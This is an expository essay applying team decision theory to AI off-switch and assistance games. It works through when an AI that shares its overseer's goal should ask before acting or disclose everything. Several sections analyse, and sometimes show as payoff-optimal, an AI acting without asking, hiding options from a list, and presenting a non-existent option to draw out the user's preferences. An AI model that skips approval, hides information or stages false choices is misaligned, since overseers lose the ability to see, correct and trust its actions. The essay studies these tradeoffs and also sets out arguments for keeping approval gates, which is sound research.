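An agent with partial information could work out what the pair would do if both knew everything, then replace whatever it doesn't know with its best estimate. *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling* (Gattami, 2011) credits Radner with showing that this method is not optimal for teams with quadratic costs, and recounts that researchers had believed for a while that it would work.

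In the delivery example with $k = 1$, the pooled rule for the AI is $x = (2\theta_A + \theta_H)/3$. The AI's best estimate of $\theta_H$ is 0, so the shortcut gives $x = 2\theta_A/3$. By the same reasoning, the overseer uses $y = 2\theta_H/3$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, each of the two timing errors adds 1/9 to the expected loss and the mismatch adds 8/9, for a total of 10/9. The best separate rules have an expected loss of 1, so the shortcut causes a convention loss of 1/9.

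The shortcut's estimates are as good as they can be, but each agent wrongly expects its partner to react to information that the partner doesn't have. Suppose again that traffic makes an hour's delay ideal for the delivery, and that the staff's best time is the usual one. Under the pooled rules, the delivery comes 40 minutes late and the staff come 20 minutes late, so the staff wait 20 minutes. An AI that uses the shortcut also delays the delivery by 40 minutes, which makes sense only if the overseer has the staff come 20 minutes late. But she can't see the traffic, so the staff come on time and wait 40 minutes.

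The same mistake is possible in Groves and Radner's model of a firm. A resource manager divides a scarce supply among several enterprises, and each enterprise manager chooses a production technique. If everyone knew everything, an enterprise that could use the resource well would get more of it, and its manager would choose a technique to suit the larger supply. Without communication, the resource manager's best rule is to divide the supply equally. An enterprise manager who still chose the technique for the larger supply would be planning for more than the enterprise will receive, because the resource manager doesn't know that it could use more.

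How much the shortcut costs depends heavily on $k$. The following figures are for $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| $k$ | Pooled information | Best separate rules | Both use the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.111 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 1.818 | 5.941 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 1.980 | 50.99 |

The shortcut is nearly harmless when the interaction is weak but very harmful when it is strong, because each agent still follows about half of its own signal when it should follow almost none of it. Once $k$ exceeds $1+\sqrt{2}$ (about 2.41), the pair would do better to ignore both signals and always keep to the usual time, at a cost of 2. At $k = 10$, the convention loss from the shortcut is nearly five times the information loss.

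Replacing unknowns with estimates does work for one agent who controls both actions. If the AI scheduled the staff as well as the delivery but still couldn't see the rota, its best plan at $k = 1$ would be $x = 2\theta_A/3$ and $y = \theta_A/3$. It would lose 4/3, while the pair deciding separately loses only 1, because nobody would be using the rota. Above $k = 2.41$, matching the two actions matters enough that the AI does better making both decisions, even without seeing the rota, than the pair does deciding separately. At $k = 10$, the AI would lose 1.476, and the pair would lose 1.818 with the best separate rules.

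### Correcting the mistake

Either agent can correct its half of the mistake alone. The only feature of the overseer's rule that affects the AI's best reply is her average action, which is 0 under both the shortcut and the optimal rule. At $k = 1$, the AI's best choice is therefore $x = \theta_A/2$ in both cases, and switching to it lowers the expected loss from 10/9 to 19/18. In the File Deletion Game, by contrast, an agent that switches conventions alone makes things worse.

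The error caused by a wrong belief about the partner's average action also shrinks with repeated replies. Suppose the AI thinks that the overseer always brings the staff in an hour late. At $k = 1$ it makes the delivery half an hour late on average. If the overseer learns this and replies, her staff will be a quarter of an hour late on average, and each further reply halves the delay. In general, each reply multiplies the error by $k/(1+k)$. Iterated best response, which can get stuck in the File Deletion Game, therefore always converges to the team optimum here. Convergence can be slow when the actions interact strongly. At $k = 100$, each reply removes only about 1 per cent of the error.

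### A one-way channel

Suppose the AI can tell the overseer about the traffic, but she can't tell it about the rota. She now knows $\theta_A$ and can predict $x$, so her best reply is $y = (\theta_H + kx)/(1+k)$. The AI can count on that reaction, and its first-order condition becomes

$$(1+k)\,x = \theta_A + \frac{k^2}{1+k}\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1+k}{1+2k}\,\theta_A.$$

At $k = 1$ this is $2\theta_A/3$, the rule the shortcut recommends. That rule, which was a mistake when the overseer couldn't see the traffic, is optimal now that she can.

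The expected loss with the channel is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{1+2k} + \frac{k}{1+k}\right),$$

exactly halfway between the loss with pooled information and the loss with none exchanged. At $k = \sigma^2 = 1$ it is 5/6, compared with 2/3 and 1. The one-way channel closes half the gap for every value of $k$, and by symmetry a channel from the overseer to the AI would do equally well.

Both agents have to change their rules to get the full benefit of the traffic report, even though the AI learns nothing new. If the overseer starts using the report but the AI keeps to $x = \theta_A/2$, the expected loss falls to 7/8, which achieves only three quarters of the possible reduction.

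The split is even only because the two signals have the same variance. In general, each signal adds its variance times $k^2/((1+k)(1+2k))$ to the information loss, and sending that signal to the other agent removes that amount. If the variance of traffic is four times that of the rota, a report from the AI removes four fifths of the information loss and a report from the overseer removes one fifth.

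## Does more information always help a pair with one goal?

In the delivery example, a report from either agent to the other lowered the pair's expected loss. More generally, if two agents share a goal exactly and follow the best rules available to them, more information never makes them worse off. But "more information" needs a careful definition when there are two agents, and the guarantee fails for pairs that follow other rules.

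### One decision-maker

The statistician David Blackwell answered the question for a single decision-maker in the early 1950s. An observation $Y$ is a *garbling* of an observation $X$ if someone could produce $Y$ from $X$ by removing detail or adding noise, without knowing the state. Rounding a thermometer reading to "hot" or "cold" is a garbling, and so is replacing the reading with a random number a tenth of the time. Blackwell showed that $X$ is at least as useful as $Y$ in every decision problem exactly when $Y$ is a garbling of $X$.

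If $Y$ is a garbling of $X$, meaning $X$ with noise added, a person who has $X$ can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with $Y$, so having $X$ can't leave her worse off. Conversely, if $Y$ is not a garbling of $X$, there is some decision problem in which $Y$ is worth more. For many pairs of observations, therefore, neither is better for every decision, just as a test for rust is more useful to some engineers and a test for cracks to others.

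### The version for teams

Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, extended the comparison to agents with a common payoff. With two agents, it matters how the noise added to one observation relates to the noise added to the other. A garbling is *independent* if each agent's observation gets its own noise, which doesn't depend on what the other agent saw. It is *coordinated* if a random draw, unrelated to the state or the observations, picks one of several independent garblings. For example, a coin toss might decide whether to blur the overseer's observation or the AI's.

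Garber and colleagues apply an existing theorem about common-payoff games to off-switch games. Under this theorem, one information structure has at least as high a team optimum as another in every common-payoff game if and only if the second is a coordinated garbling of the first. Garber and colleagues note that the proof covers only finite sets of states and observations.

Coordinated noise can't help a pair with one goal. If the noise is independent, agents with the clean observations can each add their own noise in private and follow their old rules, which gives them their old payoff. If a coin toss coordinated the noise, their old payoff was an average over the coin's two outcomes. At least one outcome gives a payoff at least as high as that average, so they can agree beforehand to act as if the coin had landed that way.

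The converse has a geometric proof. Because coin tosses can mix garblings in any proportion, the structures that can be produced by garbling a given structure form a convex set. If another structure lies outside this set, a plane separates it from the set. The plane's coefficients can serve as the payoffs of a game in which each agent announces an observation, and in that game the outside structure is worth more than any structure in the set.

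### Noise that carries a message

Noise in one agent's observation can carry information between the agents if it can depend on what the other agent saw. Suppose a visitor is equally likely to be at the front door or the back door. The AI has a camera that shows which door. The overseer has a blank screen and must unlock one. The pair gets 1 if she unlocks the right door and 0 otherwise, so the team optimum is an expected score of 1/2.

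Now suppose the AI's camera goes dark and the overseer's screen shows F or B, whichever the camera would have shown. A program could generate these new observations from the old pair without knowing anything else about the state, so they are a garbling of the old pair. Yet the team optimum rises to 1. The garbling isn't coordinated, because neither private noise nor a coin toss could put the AI's observation on the overseer's screen.

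Garber and colleagues give a similar example using their game in which acting is worthwhile only if the agents' two numbers differ. The team optimum is 3/4 when each agent sees its own number. If the AI sees nothing and the overseer sees only whether the numbers differ, the pair gets 1. Together they now know less, because they can't work out what the numbers were, but the overseer knows the one fact the decision depends on.

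### A higher optimum and a worse outcome

The theorem compares team optima, and a pair that gets new information may not reach the new optimum. In the File Deletion Game, if the AI could not check whether the code is legacy or modern, its best rule would be to ask every time. The overseer would approve only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff would be 1. Being able to check raises the team optimum to 7/4.

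But once the AI can check the code, its requests can carry information, and the pair can fail to use the best convention for interpreting them. They get only 3/4 if both settle on the legacy convention, and less than 0 if they follow different conventions. In either case they would have done better if the AI had never learned to check the code, because the convention loss is larger than the gain in the team optimum.

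### The same report or separate reports

The theorem can't rank every pair of information structures. It leaves open some of the most practical choices, such as whether two agents should rely on the same source or on different ones. Jacques Crémer compared these two options in 1990, in a model of a firm that Ui restates. Under *shared knowledge* both agents have the same observation, while under *diversified knowledge* each has its own equally accurate observation, with errors unrelated to the other's.

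Suppose an AI orders stock for a shop and its overseer hires the staff. Both decisions depend on demand, $\theta$. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which stock and staff exceed the usual level, and let the payoff, relative to the usual plan, be

$$-x^2 - y^2 + 2\rho xy + 2\theta(x+y),$$

where $\rho$ is between −1 and 1. If $\rho$ is positive, the actions are *complements*: extra stock is worth more when there are extra staff to sell it. If $\rho$ is negative, they are *substitutes*. This would be the case if both agents were ordering the same goods from different suppliers, since each order makes the other less useful.

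Crémer found that shared knowledge is better for complements and diversified knowledge is better for substitutes. When $\rho = 0$, the two kinds of knowledge are equally good. According to Ui, Andrea Prat showed in 1996 that the result holds without quadratic payoffs or normal signals.

Suppose demand is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each market report equals demand plus an error, also with variance 1. Ui's formula then gives an expected payoff of $1/(1-\rho)$ if both agents read the same report and $2/(2-\rho)$ if they read different ones. The last row of the table gives the payoff if both agents read both reports.

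| What the agents read | Complements ($\rho = 1/2$) | Substitutes ($\rho = -1/2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Both read the same report | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Each reads a separate report | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Both read both reports | 2.67 | 0.89 |

With complements, each agent should respond more strongly to a report if its partner will respond too. When they read the same report, each knows exactly what the other will do, so both can respond strongly. If the report puts demand one unit above normal, the AI orders one extra unit of stock, compared with two thirds of a unit when the overseer reads a different report. Even if the report is wrong, the stock will match the staff. With substitutes, an error in a shared report makes both agents order too much, while errors in separate reports partly cancel out.

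The table also shows that a pair can have a small information loss without being well informed. Two agents who read the same report have no information loss, because neither knows anything that the other doesn't. With substitutes, agents who read separate reports have an information loss of 0.09 but do 0.13 better than agents who read the same report.

When an overseer checks an AI's work, her information and the AI's are often substitutes, since an error needs to be caught only once. An overseer who reads the same sources the AI used will tend to miss what it missed. She would probably do better with a source the AI hadn't used, even one that is no more accurate.

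### The first small amount of information

Even when more information helps, a little of it may be worth almost nothing. Radner and the economist Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first slight improvement on pure noise has a marginal value of zero. If information has any cost, a very small amount is then not worth buying, although a larger amount might be.

The delivery example shows how this works. Suppose the overseer gets a noisy report on the traffic, and let $t$ be the correlation between the report and the true traffic. With $k = \sigma^2 = 1$, solving the first-order conditions shows that the report lowers the pair's expected loss by

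$$\frac{t^2}{2(4-t^2)}.$$

A perfect report is worth 1/6, as before. A report with a correlation of 0.5 is worth 1/30, a fifth as much. A report with a correlation of 0.1 is worth 0.00125, less than 1 per cent of the value of a perfect one.

When the report is pure noise, the overseer ignores it under the best rules. If it becomes slightly informative, she gains nothing until she responds to it, and she should respond only slightly. The gain is roughly the product of a small improvement in what she knows and a small change in what she does, so it is very small.

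Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and signals, although the effect also occurs in some cases with infinitely many, including this one. They also needed the chance of each signal in each state, and the best response to each signal, to change smoothly as the information improves from pure noise.

The best response does not change smoothly if the agent starts out indifferent between two actions. Suppose an overseer must approve or refuse a plan that is worth 1 if it is sound and −1 if it isn't, and a warning light is right with probability $p$. If she begins with even odds, approving and refusing are equally good, so even a slightly reliable light can make one better than the other. The light is worth $p - 1/2$, so its value rises at a steady rate as $p$ increases from 1/2. If she begins 60 per cent confident that the plan is sound, she will approve it whatever the light shows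 unless $p$ is above 0.6, so a light that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her.

The result also depends on how information is measured. Suppose the overseer's report is an average of several noisy traffic readings. If the readings are very noisy, $t^2$ and the value of the report both rise almost in proportion to the number of readings at first, so the first reading is worth about as much as the next. The result means that a slight correlation is nearly worthless, but not that the first item of data always is.

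### An overseer who infers nothing from a request

The theorems of Blackwell and of Lehrer and colleagues both assume that agents can ignore information that doesn't help them. Some overseers can't, or don't know when they should, so more information can make the pair worse off even though both want exactly the same thing.

Garber and colleagues prove this for an overseer who infers nothing from a request. Their example has six equally likely states. For illustration, suppose an AI could run a maintenance script on a database, and only the AI knows whether the script has been tested. The overseer knows whether the database is a test copy, live or under audit. Running the script has the following payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

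| Database | Tested script | Untested script |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 1 | 1 |
| Live | 2 | −3 |
| Under audit | −4 | −4 |

When the overseer has full detail about the database, she approves the script on the test copy. She refuses it during an audit and on the live database, where its average payoff is −1/2. The AI's best reply is to ask every time, and the pair gets 1/3.

Now suppose the overseer sees only whether an audit is under way. If there isn't one, the average payoff from running the script is 1/4, so she approves. The AI can rely on this, so it asks for approval when the script is tested and stops when it isn't. The pair gets 1/2. Because she sees less detail, the overseer leaves the decision about the live database to the AI, which knows whether the script is safe to run there.

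An overseer who understood the AI's rule would get 1/2 with or without the extra detail. Given full detail, she would realize that the AI asks only about tested scripts, and she would approve them on the live database too. So the extra detail doesn't change the team optimum, but it creates a convention loss of 1/6 for an overseer who ignores the meaning of a request.

Giving the AI more information can't do this kind of damage. Because this overseer's rule doesn't depend on what the AI does, an AI that knows her rule can treat her as part of its environment. It then faces a problem with one decision-maker, and Blackwell's theorem applies.

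### An overseer who errs when the options are close

Emmons and colleagues give an example in which the overseer understands everything she reads but sometimes picks the wrong option. She is about to run a command with one of two flags. The better flag is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The AI can show her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. Neither has any private information.

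An overseer who never made mistakes would pick the better flag in both cases and get 4 on average. This overseer is *Boltzmann-rational*, a common model of human error in which people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. If one option is better by $d$, she picks the worse one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta d}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that she makes fewer mistakes. Emmons and colleagues set $\beta = 1$.

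With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4 and picks the wrong one 1.8 per cent of the time. Her expected payoff is $4 \times 0.982$, or about 3.93. With the full manual, she almost never errs when the better flag is worth 7. When it is worth 1, she picks the wrong flag 27 per cent of the time. Her expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12 \times 7 \times 0.9991 + \tfrac12 \times 1 \times 0.731 \approx 3.86.$$

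The manual nearly doubles her loss from mistakes, from 0.07 to 0.14. Each mistake it causes adds only 1 to her loss, but it causes many of them.

The manual does harm because she sometimes learns from it that the choice hardly matters, and then chooses carelessly. Emmons and colleagues suggest that she is more likely to misread the manual because it is long and complicated. That may be true of real manuals, but length plays no part in the calculation, so a summary as long as the manual would work just as well as a short one.

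The effect depends on how error-prone she is. In this example, calculating the payoffs for other values of $\beta$ shows that the manual is better when $\beta$ is below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues show that, in any single decision, further information never hurts a Boltzmann-rational person whose $\beta$ is close enough to zero. If $\beta$ is large enough, further information hurts her when it tells her only how much better the best option is, but helps her when it can change which option is best.

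A summary is safe to prefer only if it preserves the ranking of the options. If the summary named the wrong flag one time in ten, even an overseer who always followed it would get only 3.6, and the manual would be better.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated an overseer who chooses among five products. A product's value is the sum of two attributes, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. She sees one attribute of every product and chooses by it, with Boltzmann errors. The AI sees the other attribute of two products and can hide any of the five. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products. As her choices became more reliable, hiding that many did more harm than good.

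At one extreme, an overseer who chooses at random gets 1.00 on average from the full list. She gets 1.21 if the AI leaves only the product it expects to be best, because the AI has then made the decision for her. At the other extreme, an overseer who always picks the highest attribute she can see gets 1.33 from the full list. Leaving her only one product would cut this to 1.21, while hiding just the least promising one would raise it slightly, to 1.35.

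## Would an AI with the same goal always ask first and disclose everything?

An overseer is sometimes worse off if an AI that shares her goal exactly checks with her before it acts and shows her everything it can. In the File Deletion Game, the best pair of rules has the AI run legacy code without asking. In the original off-switch game, asking first doesn't leave the human worse off, because she knows everything that matters to the decision.

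### Why asking helps in the original game

The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game can act, wait for the human's decision or switch off. Acting is worth $U$ and switching off is worth 0. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If the robot waits, she approves when $U$ is positive and refuses when it is negative, so the pair gets whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. If the robot decides alone, it can only compare averages. Waiting is never worse, because

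$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ \geq\ \max(E[U], 0).$$

It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she approves 60 per cent of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once, because she stops the bad bookings.

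Asking also helps slightly when an AI is nearly sure of the answer. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, the assistant is 90 per cent confident that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5.

### What the guarantee assumes

Asking first helps only if the human's answer depends on what the action is worth. If the user in the first hotel example approved or refused by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 5, half as much as booking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

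Small errors in hearing the answer matter most when the AI is already confident. Neth points out that an assistant might mishear "yes" as "no" or the reverse. If it is equally likely to mishear either answer, asking in the first hotel example still beats booking at once unless the assistant mishears more than about 31 per cent of answers. In the second example, where it is already 90 per cent confident, the limit is only 1.2 per cent.

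Asking must also reduce the payoff by little or nothing. If it took away more than 0.5, asking would be a mistake in the second hotel example. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also discusses how the best strategy depends on how much sending a message reduces the payoff. In Tong's warehouse, asking lowers the payoff by 100 and stopping a dangerous grab raises it by 840. So under the best rules, the robot should ask about a dangerous grab if there is more than a 12 per cent chance that the operator would want to stop it. How often shelves are unsound doesn't affect this threshold, because the robot has already checked the shelf when it decides whether to ask.

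The AI must also value information and be able to use it. Neth notes that some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and that an agent following one of them may turn down free information because it might be misleading. An AI that shares its overseer's payoff in the team-theory sense avoids this problem because it maximizes the average payoff. But Neth raises another problem that such an AI would still face. Updating beliefs exactly by the rules of probability is computationally intractable, and an AI that isn't certain it will update correctly can sometimes do better by refusing free information.

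Finally, the game has only one robot and one round. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether the incentive to accept human intervention still holds when several AIs act together.

### When one agent knows everything the other knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark in a footnote that an AI would need an off switch even if it knew the human's wishes perfectly, because she might know a fact that it doesn't. Garber and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which the AI knows something she doesn't.

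An agent's observations are *redundant* if they add no information about the state to what the other agent observes. Suppose an overseer reads a full server log and the AI reads a summary of it. The AI's observations are redundant, so there is an optimal pair of rules under which the AI always asks. If the AI has the log and the overseer has the summary, there is an optimal pair under which the AI never asks. The better-informed agent can make the decision alone because the other agent has no information that would improve it.

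This holds even if neither agent knows the whole state. For example, the overseer should still decide when the log leaves out the cause of a fault, as long as she knows at least as much as the AI.

Free and complete communication has the same effect. If either the AI or the overseer can send the other everything they have observed, the recipient can make every decision. If both can, they get the same payoff whichever of them decides.

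### Better information, fewer requests

These two extremes suggest that an AI should ask more often as its overseer becomes better informed. Garber and colleagues use a variant of the File Deletion Game to show that this isn't always true. The overseer's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and only the AI knows the code's type. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

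| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the overseer sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. If it begins with 2, she should approve. If it begins with 1, type A is worth −1/2 on average and type B is worth −1, so she should refuse regardless of the AI's type. The AI can't improve on those decisions, so it asks every time. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

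If the overseer can see the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A without asking and to ask about type B, which she approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, and the AI asks half as often.

She would also gain from the extra detail if the AI had to ask every time. She would approve on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and get 7/6, which is more than before but less than 4/3 because she would refuse type A on version 1.0, where it is worth running.

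| | Overseer sees the first digit | Overseer sees the full version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI must always ask | 1 | 7/6 |
| Best pair of rules (team optimum) | 1 | 4/3 |
| Both know the version detail and the code type (pooled optimum) | 1 | 5/3 |

The overseer's extra knowledge raises the team optimum, but it raises the pooled optimum by more, so the information loss goes from 0 to 1/3. When she saw only the first digit, the type of code made no difference to the right decision, so she lost nothing by not knowing it. Once she sees the full version number, the right decision on versions 1.0 and 1.1 depends on the type, which only the AI knows.

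Making the AI less informed can also reduce asking. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but might introduce new ones. A novice always benefits, while an expert benefits only if there are many bugs. An AI that can tell "few", "some" and "many" apart asks the programmer in the first two cases and goes ahead in the third, for an expected payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases and asks only when there are few. The expected payoff falls to 5/3, and the AI asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds. A designer who limited what the AI could see to make it ask more would get the opposite result.

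### A request is also a message

The overseer in the three-version example can't see the type of code, so she has to use one list of approved versions for every request. The ideal list is 1.0 and 2.0 for type A, and 1.1 and 2.0 for type B. If the AI asks about both types, her list can't be ideal for both. If it asks only about type B, she knows that every request is about type B and can use the ideal list for that type.

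The AI must then either always run type A or never run it. Always running it gives a total payoff of 2 across the three versions. The total would be 1 if the AI asked and she applied the list for type B, and 0 if the AI never ran type A. So the AI runs it without asking.

When the overseer sees only the first digit, a list must treat 1.0 and 1.1 alike. The best list is then "2.0 only" for both types, and the AI has no reason to save its requests for one type.

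Garber and colleagues say that the most useful message for a request to convey can change when someone learns more. But the AI can ask less often even if the overseer infers nothing from its requests. In this example, such an overseer would use the same lists. Garber and colleagues' more general explanation is that new information lets the pair run the code in combinations of states they couldn't single out before, and the best new combination may need more requests or fewer.

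### One extra message can reduce asking

Garber and colleagues construct a game in which an AI asks less often after gaining one extra message it can send when it asks, then goes back to always asking after gaining another. The version below changes three of their payoffs because, in the original, always asking ties with asking selectively. The AI knows which of three programs it has, the overseer knows which of four computers she has, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

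| Computer | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the AI can only ask, the overseer has one list of approved computers, and the safe choice is computer 4 alone. The AI always asks, and the expected payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.

If the AI can attach one of two messages, the overseer can have two lists, one for each message. The AI does best by using one message for X, which she approves on computers 1 and 4, and the other for Y, which she approves on computers 2 and 4. If Z shared Y's message, it would run on computers 2 and 4 for a total payoff of 8, while running it on every computer without asking gives 9. The AI therefore asks only about X and Y, and the expected payoff rises to 39/12 = 3.25.

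With a third message, every program has its own list. The AI can again ask every time, for an expected payoff of 43/12, or about 3.58.

In this example, adding the second message means the AI asks in two thirds of cases instead of all of them. In Garber and colleagues' construction, X and Y can be made arbitrarily rare, with larger payoffs to compensate, so one extra message can move the AI from always asking to almost never asking.

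Taking messages away from the overseer can have a similar effect. In another of their games, she can send the AI one of two signals before it acts. Removing these signals lowers the pair's payoff from 1.3 to 1 and reduces how often the AI asks from 40 per cent of cases to 20 per cent.

### Hiding items from a list

An AI that shares the overseer's goal may also have reason to hide things from her. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some are available, some are compatible with her other software, and at least one is both. She asks her computer for a list of the available versions. The AI knows which versions are compatible but cannot tell her. It can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. The user and the AI share a payoff of 1 if she installs a version that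 works and 0 otherwise.

If the AI hides nothing, the overseer has to guess, and she picks a working version about 53 per cent of the time when all the possible combinations are equally likely. If the AI hides every incompatible version, whatever she picks will work.

Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the payoff but given the human a more informative observation. By this definition, 1,023 of the AI's 1,024 possible actions interfere, since only one leaves the whole list visible. Every optimal pair of rules in this game uses some of these interfering actions.

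Hiding versions from a list can give a user information that the full list wouldn't, if she knows the AI's rule for hiding them and doesn't just consider one omission at a time. Suppose version 12 is missing. If she doesn't know why, she can't tell whether it is unavailable or hidden, so she knows less than she would from the full list. But if she knows that the AI hides exactly the incompatible versions, she also learns that every version left on the list is compatible. The deletions can carry the AI's private information because they depend on what it has seen. Noise that depends on the other agent's observation can carry information in the same way.

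She can choose correctly without knowing the AI's rule, because she only has to pick from the list. But if she thinks the list is complete, she will wrongly believe that the hidden versions don't exist, and might plan a later project on that basis. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the rule can form accurate probabilities despite the interference.

### Judging the whole policy

The same researchers therefore also define interference for policies. An AI's policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the world and the payoff but give the human more information, assuming she knows which policy the AI follows. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of human and AI policies in which the AI's policy does not interfere in this sense.

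Replacing a policy with a more informative one doesn't lower the payoff, because the human can always add the noise herself, as in Blackwell's theorem. But there may be infinitely many policies, each more informative than the last. Emmons and colleagues therefore choose, from the optimal policies, the one that leaves a human who acts at random with the least uncertainty about the state.

This theorem guarantees that at least one optimal pair is open at the level of policies. Others may not be, and an AI trained only for payoff could learn one of those. The theorem's standard for openness is also demanding. If an AI knows that a door is locked and could show this by trying the handle without lowering the payoff, failing to try it counts as interference.

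If the AI could send the human unlimited messages that took no time or effort, it wouldn't need to hide anything. It could leave the list alone and say which versions are compatible. An optimal pair of policies would then exist in which none of the AI's individual actions interferes with what the human sees, and she takes what she sees at face value. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real communication is this good, because reading takes time and people and AIs sometimes misunderstand each other.

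If the AI has no private information and the human follows her best rule, the AI never needs to take an interfering action. But it can still have a reason to simplify what she sees if she is prone to errors, as in the example where a short summary worked better than the full manual.

### A false choice as a question

In the CUDA example, hiding versions helps the AI tell the human something. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the AI alters what the human sees to learn something from her. She is choosing between two computers in a cluster, and the AI will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. The AI doesn't know either preference.

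Suppose both computers have ordinary processors of different brands. If she sees them as they are, she picks her favourite brand, for a payoff of 1, and the AI learns nothing about which type she prefers. Its later choice is worth 10 if it matches that preference and 0 if it doesn't. With even odds, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6.

The AI can instead make one of the computers look as if it has graphics chips. She then chooses by type, which reveals her stronger preference. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the AI's later choice is always right. The total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

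This is interference at both levels. The pair could get the same payoff without it if she used her choice as a code, with the first computer meaning "graphics chips" and the second meaning "ordinary processors". But she would have to ignore the brands in front of her, and she and the AI would have to agree on the code beforehand. A channel from the AI to her doesn't solve the problem, because she is the one with information to share. If messages can go both ways, she can state her preference and the AI has no need to mislead her.

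Emmons and colleagues agree that it is reasonable for an AI to ask first about a single decision, but they are considering an AI that makes many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden.

### How much should it hide?

Hiding options can destroy useful information as well as convey it. Emmons and colleagues studied this tradeoff in their simulation with five products, where the human chooses by the first of two attributes and the AI can see only the second. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The AI hides a fixed number of products in each setting, picking those whose second attribute it expects to be lowest and treating any value it can't see as average.

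They varied how many second attributes the AI could see, from none to all five. When it could see none, every extra product it hid lowered the payoff. The more it could see, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. The table shows expected payoffs calculated from their design for a human who always picks the product with the highest attribute she can see.

| Products hidden | AI sees none | AI sees two | AI sees all five |
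|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An AI that sees the second attribute of all five products should hide two or three of them. If it hides four, it makes the choice for the overseer and uses nothing she knows, so the pair does no better than if the AI had hidden nothing.

Hiding products is also a crude way to communicate. If the AI sees all five second attributes and can tell her what they are, the expected payoff rises from 1.33 to 1.48. Hiding two or three products achieves a little over half of that gain.

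### Should an AI be made to ask anyway?

If the payoff in these models is really the overseer's, an AI that asks less to raise it is doing what she wants. Making it ask every time lowers her payoff by 1/6 in the three-version example and by 3/4 in the File Deletion Game. Emmons and colleagues similarly argue about disclosure that not all interference is inherently bad, since the interference in their optimal solutions is for the human's benefit.

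Garber and colleagues question whether the payoff is really the overseer's own. It may only be the function that best approximates what she acts to maximize, and most ways of writing down payoffs can't express some of the more complex things people want. An AI that avoids being switched off to maximize such a function could be acting against her. The false choice between two computers shows how this might happen. Many people would object to being shown an option that doesn't exist, but that model's payoff doesn't include the objection. Neth considers the ability to switch AIs off a plausible minimal requirement for preventing harm, even for someone who thinks existential risk from AI is remote.

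Much of this disagreement is about how likely the AI is to have the wrong goal, and how much harm it could then do. Suppose that in the three-version example the AI might have a faulty goal that makes it run all the code it can. Without a gate, an AI with that goal would lower the expected payoff to 1/2. A gate that blocks any code the overseer hasn't approved would keep the payoff at 7/6, assuming that she sees the full version number and the AI then asks about everything. If the AI's goal is correct, the gate lowers the payoff by 1/6. The gate is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a faulty goal is above one in five. In the File Deletion Game, where selective asking is more valuable, the same calculation gives a threshold of three in five.

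Those are high thresholds, but they depend on the worst outcome being fairly mild. If running type B on version 1.0 meant a loss of 50 instead of 5, the threshold in the three-version example would fall from one in five to one in fifty. A pair with a shared goal would still lose 1/6 from the gate, because neither plan ever runs type B on version 1.0.

The gate would reduce the payoff less if the AI could explain its requests. When the AI can report everything it knows without lowering the payoff, always asking is already among the best plans, so protecting deferral loses nothing. The conflict between payoff and deferral comes from limits on what the AI can report and what the overseer has time to read.

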